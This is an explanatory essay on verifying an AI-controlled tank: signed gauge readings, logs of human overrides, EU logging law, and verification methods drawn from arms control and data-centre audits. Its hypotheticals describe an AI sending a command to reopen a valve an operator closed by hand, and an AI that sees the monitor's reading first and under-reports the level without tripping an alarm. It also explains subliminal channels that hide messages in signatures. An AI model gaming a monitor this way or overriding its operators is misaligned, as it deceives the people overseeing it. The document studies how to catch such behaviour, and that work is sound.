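A signature from the logging machine proves only what the machine wrote. If faulty or malicious software changes a gauge reading from 2.10 m to 2.00 m in transit, the machine will sign 2.00 m. Witnesses cannot detect this because the change happens before the entry reaches the log.

A gauge with its own secure chip can close this gap. The chip signs each reading together with the gauge's serial number and a counter that only goes up. The counter prevents anyone from passing off yesterday's reading as today's. The log stores the signed message exactly as it arrived, next to any converted or averaged value, so an investigator can repeat the calculation.

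How much protection a signing chip gives depends on where it sits. A gauge that sends a plain 4–20 mA current cannot sign anything, so the earliest point where its readings can be signed is the converter at the other end of the wire. If damp in the junction box lets 0.32 mA leak away, the converter will sign a reading of 2.00 m when the gauge measured 2.10 m. A chip inside the gauge guards against errors from the wire and the conversion, but not against errors that arise because the gauge has slipped up the wall or the liquid has become less dense. At Taum Sauk, the recorded level would have been wrong even if the readings had carried valid signatures.

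If the budget covers only one improvement, a second gauge of a different type is usually a better purchase than signing. It can reveal a false reading, and also a forged one if the forger cannot reach both gauges. Signing becomes worthwhile when the plant's owner is under suspicion, because the owner controls all the software between the gauge and the log.

### A full entry for the tank

In the eight-entry log used earlier to explain hash trees, entry 7 said only that an operator closed the inlet by hand at 14:12. Suppose that half a minute later the AI tried to open it again. A useful entry would contain the following:

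| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Number | 7, following the alert in entry 6 |
| AI's latest report | Level 2.00 m at 14:10:00, received at 14:10:01 |
| Observer's readings | 2.10 m at 14:10:00 and 2.12 m at 14:12:00, each ± 5 cm, signed by gauge G2, calibrated on 2 November |
| Override | Operator 17 switched the inlet valve to manual and closed it at 14:12:05 |
| Operator's reason | "Gauges disagree and level is rising" |
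| Command refused | AI's command to set the inlet to 0.4 m³ a minute, sent at 14:12:31 |
| What refused it | Observer, software version 3.2 |
| Authority | Operator 17: on shift until 22:00, with permission to move this valve. Observer: may block commands to this valve, by order of the plant manager on 1 October |
| Rule applied | Rule 4, version 2: no AI command to a valve that a person has switched to manual |
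| Clocks | Panel, AI and observer agreed to within 0.5 seconds at 14:00 |
| Result | Level 2.08 m at 14:13:00, valve closed and still in manual |

The observer writes the result a minute later as entry 8, because nobody can add to entry 7 once it is in the chain.

The gauge's uncertainty lets an investigator confirm that its readings contradicted the AI's report. The fall from 2.12 to 2.08 m is smaller than the 5 cm uncertainty, but it is still good evidence that the valve closed, because errors that change slowly nearly cancel when one reading is subtracted from another taken a minute later. The calibration record should therefore also give the gauge's error in measuring changes over one minute.

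The operator's action and the AI's command were only 26 seconds apart, so the clocks must be accurate enough to show which came first. An error of half a second is small enough. If the panel's clock could be 30 seconds out, investigators could not tell whether the AI had tried to reopen a valve that a person had just closed or had sent a routine command shortly before the operator stepped in.

The rule needs a version number because someone may change it later. Without one, an investigator would read the refusal against next year's rule.

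### Why people's overrides belong in the log

The log needs to record what people do, as well as what the systems under test, the AI and the observer, do. People also make mistakes, and a person operating a valve by hand can cause an overflow as easily as a faulty command can. At Taum Sauk, people moved the backup probes and changed the shutdown software.

The observer also needs a record of overrides to check the AI's reports correctly. Suppose an operator closes the inlet and the log doesn't record it. The AI truthfully reports that its last command set the inlet to 0.4 m³ a minute, which should hold the level steady, but the level falls by 4 cm a minute. The running sum raises an alarm at the first reading, and the log now contains a false accusation against the AI.

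Unrecorded overrides can also make the AI look better than it is. If operators correct the level twice a week without logging it, the readings look excellent and the AI gets the credit. ENEOS's figure of 35 days without a manual takeover is informative only if its staff recorded every takeover.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercises. By that reasoning, the log should also include decisions not to intervene. If an operator reads the 14:10 alert and judges it to be false, the entry should show who decided this and why.

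Some overrides, such as turning a handwheel or raising a probe, leave no electronic trace on their own. A position sensor on the valve can record the handwheel being turned, and a numbered seal on the probe's bracket at least shows a later inspector that someone has moved the probe.

### When an intact log cannot settle the question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that even an intact log may not support the finding a court or regulator has to make. The argument covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. A record is enough to answer such a question only if some procedure can work out the right answer from the record's contents.

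Suppose the tank's log shows an alert at 14:10 and an automatic trip at 14:50, with nothing in between. An operator with permission to close the inlet may have sat at a working panel for those 40 minutes and ignored the alert, or the only operator on duty may have lost that permission the day before. The log would be the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether a person could have intervened.

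Janssen concludes that a record must contain the events, connect each one to the legal category in question, and include the relationship on which the answer depends, such as who had authority over what at that moment.

| Question | What a plain log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Could a person have intervened? | Alert at 14:10, trip at 14:50 | Who was on duty, whether they were allowed and able to move the valve, and how long they had |
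| Was the override authorised? | Operator 17 closed the inlet at 14:12 | When the operator received permission, which valves it covered, and whether anyone had withdrawn it by 14:12 |

The logic is hard to dispute, but it is close to the truism that a record cannot show what it does not contain. Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if the logs in use already held this information. To find out whether they do, Janssen plans to give the same cases to three panels of experts. The first will get a plain log, the second will also see how the events are connected, and the third will get the legal categories as well. If the first panel does as well as the third on questions about relationships, the criterion fails. The July 2026 report contains no results.

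Investigators might also learn who was at the panel from sources outside the log, such as a shift roster or a witness statement. But the roster may not be protected against later changes, and people may remember events differently after an accident. It is safer to record the essential facts in the log, or at least a hash of the roster at the start of each shift.

Janssen claims only that this information is necessary. A log that contains all of it can still be false. An entry for "Operator 17" proves that someone used that operator's login, not that the operator was there. If several people share a login, the entry doesn't prove which of them used it.

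### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the logs must cover events that help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The article does not require hashes, signatures or any other tamper evidence. It lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include who checked each match, so there is no such list for an AI that runs a plant.

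These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

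Many plant controllers may never fall under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. An AI system in a plant usually counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The Omnibus excludes systems that only optimise performance or automate work, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that this narrows the high-risk category. An AI that keeps a water tank at 2 m to save energy would probably fall outside the category, but one that controls a reactor's cooling water would be much harder to exclude.

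The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's logging articles. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, and the European Commission must add equivalent logging requirements to it by 2 August 2028. Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* list the AI Act articles that the new requirements must reflect. The list includes Article 12 but not Article 26, which sets how long companies that use an AI system must keep its logs. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks, points out that the protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

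The annex to the EU's Machinery Regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires machinery to collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. A tracing log of intervention data and new safety software versions must be available for five years after each upload. If machinery has self-evolving behaviour and works with some autonomy, its software-based safety systems must also record data about their decisions and keep that data for a year.

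The annex seems to use "intervention" more narrowly than the tank's log does. It means access to software and critical hardware, or changes to them, so a new alarm limit would count, but an operator closing a valve might not. The one-year rule is closer to what an observer does, since it would cover an automatic refusal or trip. Both logs exist only to show authorities that the machine meets the regulation, so they may not provide the evidence an owner wants for an accident investigation or an insurance claim.

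Cars are the one case where the rules clearly cover human overrides. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane, which the driver can override at any time, according to the copy published by MarkLines. The car's recorder must log when the system was on, when the driver overrode it and when it signalled the driver to take over. The UN group working on such recorders decided that the recorders' main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the system was in control, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Others may use the data to settle liability, but the group did not design the requirements for that. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025) reports that the UN's vehicle forum endorsed further guidance in June 2025, while experts discussed how to include recorders in a broader regulation on automated driving.

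| Rules | What the record covers | How long it lasts | Tamper evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Not required |
| Machinery Regulation | Interventions in software, safety software versions, some safety decisions | Five years, or one year for safety decisions | Required for the machine's software, but not explicitly for the log |
| UN Regulation 157 | System on or off, driver overrides, requests to take over | About six months of use | Not required, though the recorder must resist manipulation |
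| Flight recorders | Flight data and cockpit sound | The last 25 hours of flight data, and 2 or 25 hours of sound | Not required, though the casing must survive a crash |

None of these rules explicitly requires a log whose readers can detect later changes. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because it also requires protection against the corruption of safety-critical data. Technical standards may go further, since a draft European standard on AI logging, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, has clauses on protecting and retaining logs. For now, a plant will have a tamper-evident log only if its owner chooses one or a customer or insurer asks for one in a contract.

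### How long to keep the log

The AI Act requires users to keep logs under their control for at least six months, though other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period (European Commission, *Article 26*). Six months would often be too short for an accident investigation. AmerenUE mounted its gauges at Taum Sauk about a year before the reservoir failed, so if logs had been kept for only six months, the records of the installation and first calibration would have been gone.

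The owner can keep some entries longer than others. Records of overrides, calibrations and rule changes take up little space, and investigators may need them for as long as the equipment runs. The owner can delete routine readings sooner, because a hash tree allows the remaining entries to be verified without them.

Automatic deletion must stop after an accident. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the sound of the event. The tank's observer could avoid this by suspending deletion whenever it trips the plant or detects a serious disagreement.

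### Workers' privacy and the duty to delete

An override log also records who was on duty, how quickly they answered alarms and how often they disagreed with the AI. If managers use it to rank staff, operators may hesitate to override the AI or override it without leaving an entry, which would make the log less complete. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work, but the same article does not forbid using the logs to rank staff.

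US law bars accident investigators from releasing cockpit audio to the public, although they publish the relevant parts of a transcript. A plant could similarly agree with its staff that managers will see operators' identities only after an accident or a suspected rule violation.

Some rules protect privacy by limiting what a record may contain. The UN's requirements for crash recorders in cars (on EUR-Lex) exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time. That is reasonable for research into safer cars, but for the tank, an entry without a time would be useless because nobody could match it with the AI's report.

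The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a duty to delete personal data that a company no longer needs. People can also ask for erasure, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case. The duty to delete appears to conflict with a log from which nobody can remove anything unnoticed.

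The conflict is mostly avoidable if names never enter the log. The observer can store each operator's name in a separate file and put only a hash of it in the entry. A plain hash is not enough. If the plant has 40 operators, anyone can hash all 40 names and see which one matches. The observer should therefore combine the name with a long random number, different for each entry, before hashing it:

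*fingerprint = H(name, random number)*.

While the file exists, an investigator can use the name and the number to prove who acted. When the retention period ends, the owner deletes the name and the number from the file and every backup. The fingerprint stays in the log and the hash chain remains valid, but nobody can feasibly recover the name from the fingerprint. In the tank's entry, this fingerprint would replace "Operator 17", because a code reused across entries would still link one person's actions.

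Deleting an operator's name from a log entry does not always make the entry anonymous. If only one operator was working at the time of an override, the entry's timestamp and an old shift roster identify that person, so the roster needs a deletion date as well. After the name is deleted, the entry can keep the operator's role and permissions, which show that the override was authorised. The observer should log each deletion, with its date and the rule that required it, so a later auditor can tell a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide something.

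## Who owns the observer: secrecy, cost and mutual distrust

The observer's owner chooses its instruments, pays the people who calibrate them and decides who may read the log. An owner can misuse each of these powers, and the likely misuse depends on who the owner is.

| Owner | Who could falsify the readings, and why | Whom disclosure could harm |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's operator | Its own staff, to avoid a stoppage or hide a mistake | Mainly the workers whose actions the log records |
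| The AI's supplier | The supplier, to hide its product's faults | The operator, if the supplier also works for competitors |
| An insurer | The insurer, to refuse a claim, or the operator's staff, to win one | The operator, whose premium may rise |
| A regulator | The operator's staff, to avoid a fine, or a corrupt inspector | The operator, especially if competitors can request the records |
| A rival state | The inspecting state, to invent a violation, or the host state, to hide one | The host state and its companies, whose secrets may leak |

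If an outsider owns the gauge, the operator can still cheat because the gauge sits in the operator's tank, and the outsider might cheat too.

If only the AI is distrusted, the operator is the natural owner of the observer, since it has staff on site and pays for any overflow. The case for the operator is weaker when other people bear the damage, as they did below the Taum Sauk reservoir. The AI's supplier knows best how its product fails, but its sales depend on a record that shows few failures. An insurer wants accurate readings before an overflow, because an early warning saves it a payout, but after one it gains from any reading that suggests the operator was negligent.

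Distrust between rival states is the extreme case, and engineers have worked on it for decades. Some of their methods also suit milder distrust, such as that between a factory and its insurer.

### A sensor on the other side's territory

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on underground nuclear tests. Small or muffled explosions are hard to detect from abroad. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), a network that could detect them would need stations 100 to 1,000 km apart, some inside the country being monitored. The inspectors had to know that the data were genuine, and the host had to know that the stations sent nothing else.

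Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, built a station that worked as follows:

1. The inspectors lower the seismometers down a borehole together with a circuit that holds a secret key.
2. For each second of data, the circuit uses the key to calculate an authentication word, and it transmits the word with the data.
3. The host can read the data immediately, because the circuit does not encrypt them.
4. The inspectors have the same key and recalculate the word. If the host has changed a value, the two words differ.
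5. If anyone tries to raise the equipment, the circuit destroys its keys.

The host can read the seismic data, but the authentication word looks like random digits and could contain a hidden message. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, described two ways for the host to check. In one, the same key creates and verifies the authentication word, and the inspectors can give the host that key after each transmission. The host has to trust the inspectors until then, because it could forge data if it had the key earlier.

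The alternative uses a pair of keys. The device encrypts each reading with a secret key, and the host decrypts it with the other key before passing it on. Suppose a reading has 48 bits and the device adds 16 zeros before encrypting it. After decryption, the host sees only the reading and the zeros. The host cannot encrypt a false reading, and a random guess would decrypt to a value ending in 16 zeros only once in 65,536 attempts on average.

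This still requires some trust, because the inspectors could cheat in a way that Simmons (1985) described in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If two encrypted messages decrypt to the same reading, the device can send a hidden 0 or 1 by choosing between them. Simmons called this a *subliminal channel*.

Digital signatures can have the same weakness. A toy version of the ElGamal signature scheme shows how. Powers are remainders after division by 23, and the other sums are remainders after division by 22. The device has a secret number, *u* = 7, and publishes 5⁷, which leaves 17. To sign a reading *m*, it picks a random number *r*, calculates *x* = 5^*r*, and finds the *y* for which

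*m* = *ux* + *ry*.

Anyone can check the signature by confirming that 17^*x* × *x*^*y* leaves the same remainder as 5^*m*. For a reading of 10, that remainder is 9.

| Device's choice of *r* | Signature (*x*, *y*) | Remainder of 17^*x* × *x*^*y* |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11, 17 | 9 |
| 13 | 21, 3 | 9 |

Both signatures are valid. Inspectors who know *u* can solve the equation for *r*, so a device that chooses *r* deliberately can send them a number. The host cannot tell this *r* from a random one. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

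*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a 1978 plan to let the Soviet Union count the missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons said the plan was dropped because of its cost, and the National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent. The history is less certain than the mathematics, since the blog post failed to reconstruct the original attack and a reader doubted parts of the story.

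One remedy is a code with only one valid value for each reading, which the host can recalculate once it has the key.

Even then, inspectors who hold the only secret key can forge data themselves. They could report an explosion that never happened, and a third country could not tell who was lying. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons proposed chaining two or more authentication systems from different parties. Each party needs to trust only its own part, and a forgery would require all of them to collude. Simmons considered this a complete technical solution, but it assumes that the measuring system works. For the tank, the operator and the insurer could each add a code to every reading, though this would not reveal a slipped gauge.

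### Seals and enclosures

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Much of its equipment runs unattended in plants owned by the parties it is checking.

The simplest protection is a seal. IAEA's *Small device, big effect* describes the traditional type, a copper and brass cap with unique markings inside, which inspectors put on nuclear material and on their own cameras. They had to take these seals back to Vienna for verification. Inspectors can read a newer type on site, and the IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023. Electronic seals send pulses of light through a fibre loop and record when anyone opens it. According to the IAEA, operators may attach and detach these seals themselves, which saves an inspector's visit.

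The agency assumes that its adversary is the plant's operator, supported by the operator's government, according to *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008). *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) adds that this adversary knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, can probably get a copy to practise on, and can counterfeit a damaged enclosure.

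Every sensor, and every cable that carries unsigned data, therefore needs an enclosure that shows signs of tampering. This can be expensive. At one plant, the designers put the digitising electronics far from the sensors and left the cables unprotected, so workers later had to fit several hundred metres of special conduit with sealed junction boxes. Inspectors also have to examine these enclosures regularly, sometimes from scaffolding. Tolk and colleagues recommend signing data as close to the sensor as possible, because signed data can travel through ordinary cables and even the host country's network.

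An enclosure protects an instrument but not its surroundings. Someone could slip a sleeve over the tank's pressure gauge and keep the liquid inside the sleeve at 2.00 m, and the gauge would sign a correct measurement of that liquid instead of the liquid in the tank. Baldwin (2016), in *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12*, therefore includes control of the instrument's environment among five requirements for unattended measurements. The others are a secure instrument, signed output, signed inputs where necessary, and a vulnerability assessment of the whole system.

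Comparing physical measurements can catch tampering that signatures miss. The international network that monitors for nuclear tests uses locked cabinets with intrusion switches. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) shows that analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a challenge-and-response test that would check several parts of a measuring system at once, for use in future treaties. The tank's owners could do something similar by raising the gauge to a height that an inspector picks on the day.

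### Sharing an instrument

A plant and the IAEA sometimes use the same instrument, which saves money and reduces the staff's exposure to radiation. But under the rules that Tolk and Zendel describe, the operator cannot open the instrument unless an inspector is present. The agency must also approve and install every software update. The operator avoids the cost of maintenance but may have to wait for repairs.

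The agency may also withhold its measurements until the operator has declared its own figures, because every measurement has some error and an operator who knew the result could exploit that error.

The same rule would help with the tank. Suppose the true level is 2.10 m, the observer's gauge shows 2.06 m, and the observer accepts any report within 5 cm of its reading. An AI that sees the reading first can report 2.01 m, which is 9 cm too low, without raising an alarm. If it had to report first, it would risk an alarm, since it could not know that the gauge was reading low. The AI should therefore never receive the observer's measurement before it files its own report.

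Plant staff frustrated by these restrictions often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that such trust would often let staff alter the equipment or the data, leaving the agency unable to defend its conclusions. The restrictions also protect honest operators because, as Tolk and colleagues point out, an error in unauthenticated data can put a legitimate plant under suspicion.

### Letting the host remove secrets

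Some records contain secrets that the host must remove before the inspectors see them. *The Hash Box* (Hughes, Boydston and colleagues, 2023) describes a small device that British and US nuclear laboratories developed for this purpose. It reads a memory card of inspection photographs, hashes each file, sorts the hashes, and displays a single hash of the sorted list, which both sides write down. The host then takes the card, removes any sensitive photographs, and hands over the rest with the hashes of the missing ones. The inspectors recalculate the final hash, which matches only if nobody has altered the remaining photographs. In a demonstration, adding a small red circle to one picture changed the final hash.

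The inspectors cannot see what the host removed, so the two sides must agree in advance on what the host may withhold. Short entries such as tank levels would also need the long random numbers that protect operators' names, or the inspectors could guess the removed entries.

The box costs about $100 to make, so whichever side supplies it can give it to the other side to take apart afterwards. Its designers also want it to display a hash of its program to prove that the program is genuine. A rigged box could store the expected hash, so they plan to add 32 switches that set a challenge number, which changes the hash. Storing every possible hash would take about 137 gigabytes, and the chip has 128 kilobytes of program memory. The genuine program fills only a quarter of that memory, so a rigged program could still keep a copy of it and hash the copy. The designers intend to explore filling the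 rest with random numbers, which would leave less room for a copy.

### Verifying what a data centre computes

Governments might agree to run only approved AI models, or to ban certain uses, and would then need to check one another's data centres. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, proposes a design for such checks. It has to meet several requirements:

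- Confidential data stay in the data centre and do not leave even in encrypted form.
- Installers can add the system to existing AI hardware within weeks or months. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 percent of that hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent, but this is a target and not an estimate.
- Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.
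- Guards, cameras and inspections protect the equipment, because seals alone would not stop a determined state.

The only parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect, such as an optical splitter made of two fused strands of glass. The checks work as follows:

1. Network taps hash the traffic that enters and leaves a group of AI servers. The data centre's owner keeps the original data.
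2. A splitter sends the hashes to both sides. The owner recalculates them to confirm that the taps are sending nothing else.
3. The timing or brightness of the light could still carry a message. The owner's equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and back and sends it on at its own pace, while another splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the content is unchanged.
4. The inspectors later choose hashes at random, and the owner supplies the matching data to an isolated room inside the data centre. The room has at least three computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspectors and one by a third party.
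5. The computers repeat the recorded computation and check whether it followed the rules. They release a verdict only if they agree.

Each piece of traffic has only one correct hash, so the hashes cannot carry a subliminal channel. But Cankaya's taps also sign the hashes, so each hash would also need to have only one valid signature.

Inspectors could also use a *memory challenge*, in which they fill a server's memory with random data and demand random pieces back within a time limit. This leaves little space for a hidden program. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its data, could eventually replace the isolated room.

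Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a share *p* of the records breaks the rules, and every check of such a record succeeds, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

After 3,000 clean checks, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that *p* is below 0.1 percent, however large the data centre is. Cankaya also estimates that if 100 of a fleet's 200,000 processors produced about 11,000 current zero-knowledge proofs a day, a clean day would rule out violations in more than 0.028 percent of requests. At 17 billion requests a day, that still allows up to 4.8 million violations. Sampling also cannot reveal a computation whose traffic bypassed the taps.

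The system as a whole is still only a design, and Cankaya lists many open questions. Engineers have not yet built the traffic filter in fixed hardware, and they do not know whether optical splitters will work reliably on the fastest links. Much of a data centre's traffic is unrelated to AI, and accounting for all of it may be impractical. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small model on different hardware, but the software is slow. Instructions hidden in the records might manipulate any AI that reviews them.

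Deciding how to respond to a mismatch may be the hardest problem. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. If the inspectors excuse every mismatch, a cheat can pass off violations as faults, but if they treat each one as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. An inspector's computer could also be rigged to fail and leak one bit each time, so the two sides need a limit on failures. Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure for the parties to negotiate.

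### How a data centre differs from a tank

| | Tank | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | The level is 2.00 m | Only approved models ran, and only for permitted uses |
| Direct measurement | A gauge | None, though power use gives clues about the type of work |
| Repeating the event | Impossible, because the liquid has moved | Possible, if the owner kept the data and settings |
| What the raw record reveals | Perhaps a customer's demand | Trade secrets and customers' messages |
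| Time available | 50 minutes until the float switch acts | Days or longer for an audit, though harm may come sooner |

Cankaya's taps work roughly like the tank's flow meters. In principle, inspectors should be able to use what went into the servers and what the servers computed to account for everything that comes out. But a tank needs a sizeable hole to leak 0.1 m³ a minute, while data can escape as radio waves or as faint signals on a power cable. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate them. That may be enough to stop the owner from secretly running large AI workloads, but it is not enough for the isolated room, where the inspectors' computers handle the owner's secrets and even a few leaked bits could matter.

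The tank's observer does not need most of this machinery, because its gauge measures the claimed quantity directly and the readings are not very sensitive.

### Three observers for the tank

Suppose the tank's operator is choosing among three designs. The simplest adds one gauge and a hash-chained log, and the operator owns both. A larger system has its own level gauge, flow meters on the inlet and outlet, and outside witnesses for the log. The most elaborate has the same instruments under seal, belongs jointly to the operator and a regulator, and can close a second inlet valve.

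Hashing is cheap, as the Hash Box and the public certificate logs show, but instruments and people cost more. The totals in the table are illustrative: $3,000 to install and $1,000 a year for the single gauge, $20,000 and $6,000 for the separate instruments, and $100,000 and $30,000 for the joint system. The detection times are based on the running sum and the flow meter described earlier, with one reading a minute.

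| | One gauge and a chained log | Separate instruments and witnesses | Joint system with a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Gauge and calibration | Flow meters, more calibration, witnesses | Seals, second valve, inspectors' visits, approval of changes |
| Illustrative cost over ten years | $13,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Time to detect that the inlet has not moved | 7 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute |
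| Who then acts | Operators | Operators | The system, if the level becomes dangerous |
| Coverage | Level only | Level and both known flows | Level and both known flows |
| Disclosure | Nothing leaves the plant | Witnesses see only hashes | The regulator sees the readings, including customers' demand |
| New points of attack | The operator can rewrite the whole chain | Links to the witnesses, more instruments to tamper with | The trip valve, and the regulator's staff and keys |

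The flow meters would reveal the leak of 144 m³ a day that a level gauge misses. If the liquid costs $2 per m³, again an illustrative figure, the leak wastes $288 a day. The separate instruments cost $67,000 more than the single gauge, so they pay for themselves if they prevent about 233 days of leakage. If the liquid costs $20 per m³, they pay for themselves after preventing about 23 days.

The joint system costs another $320,000. If each overflow does $50,000 of damage, the system would pay for itself only by preventing seven overflows in ten years that the operators and the existing float switch would have missed, which is implausible for a water tank.

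Joint owners must also decide who controls the trip. If either owner can order a stop, the regulator, or an intruder using its access, can halt production at will. If both must agree, the operator can block a necessary stop. A better arrangement is a fixed rule, such as closing the inlet at 2.35 m, in a device that both owners have inspected and neither can command. Joint ownership also slows repairs. If a sealed gauge fails on Friday evening and the inspector comes on Monday, the operator has to stop the plant or run it without that protection for the weekend. A sealed spare would avoid this.

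For an ordinary water tank, I would start with the single gauge but send the log's latest hash to an outside witness every minute.

This costs little and prevents the operator from rewriting the log unnoticed. An inlet flow meter is the next thing to add because it detects a stuck valve sooner and reveals the hidden leak. Joint ownership is worth the cost when the tank holds something that could kill the neighbours and they do not trust the operator to stop in time.
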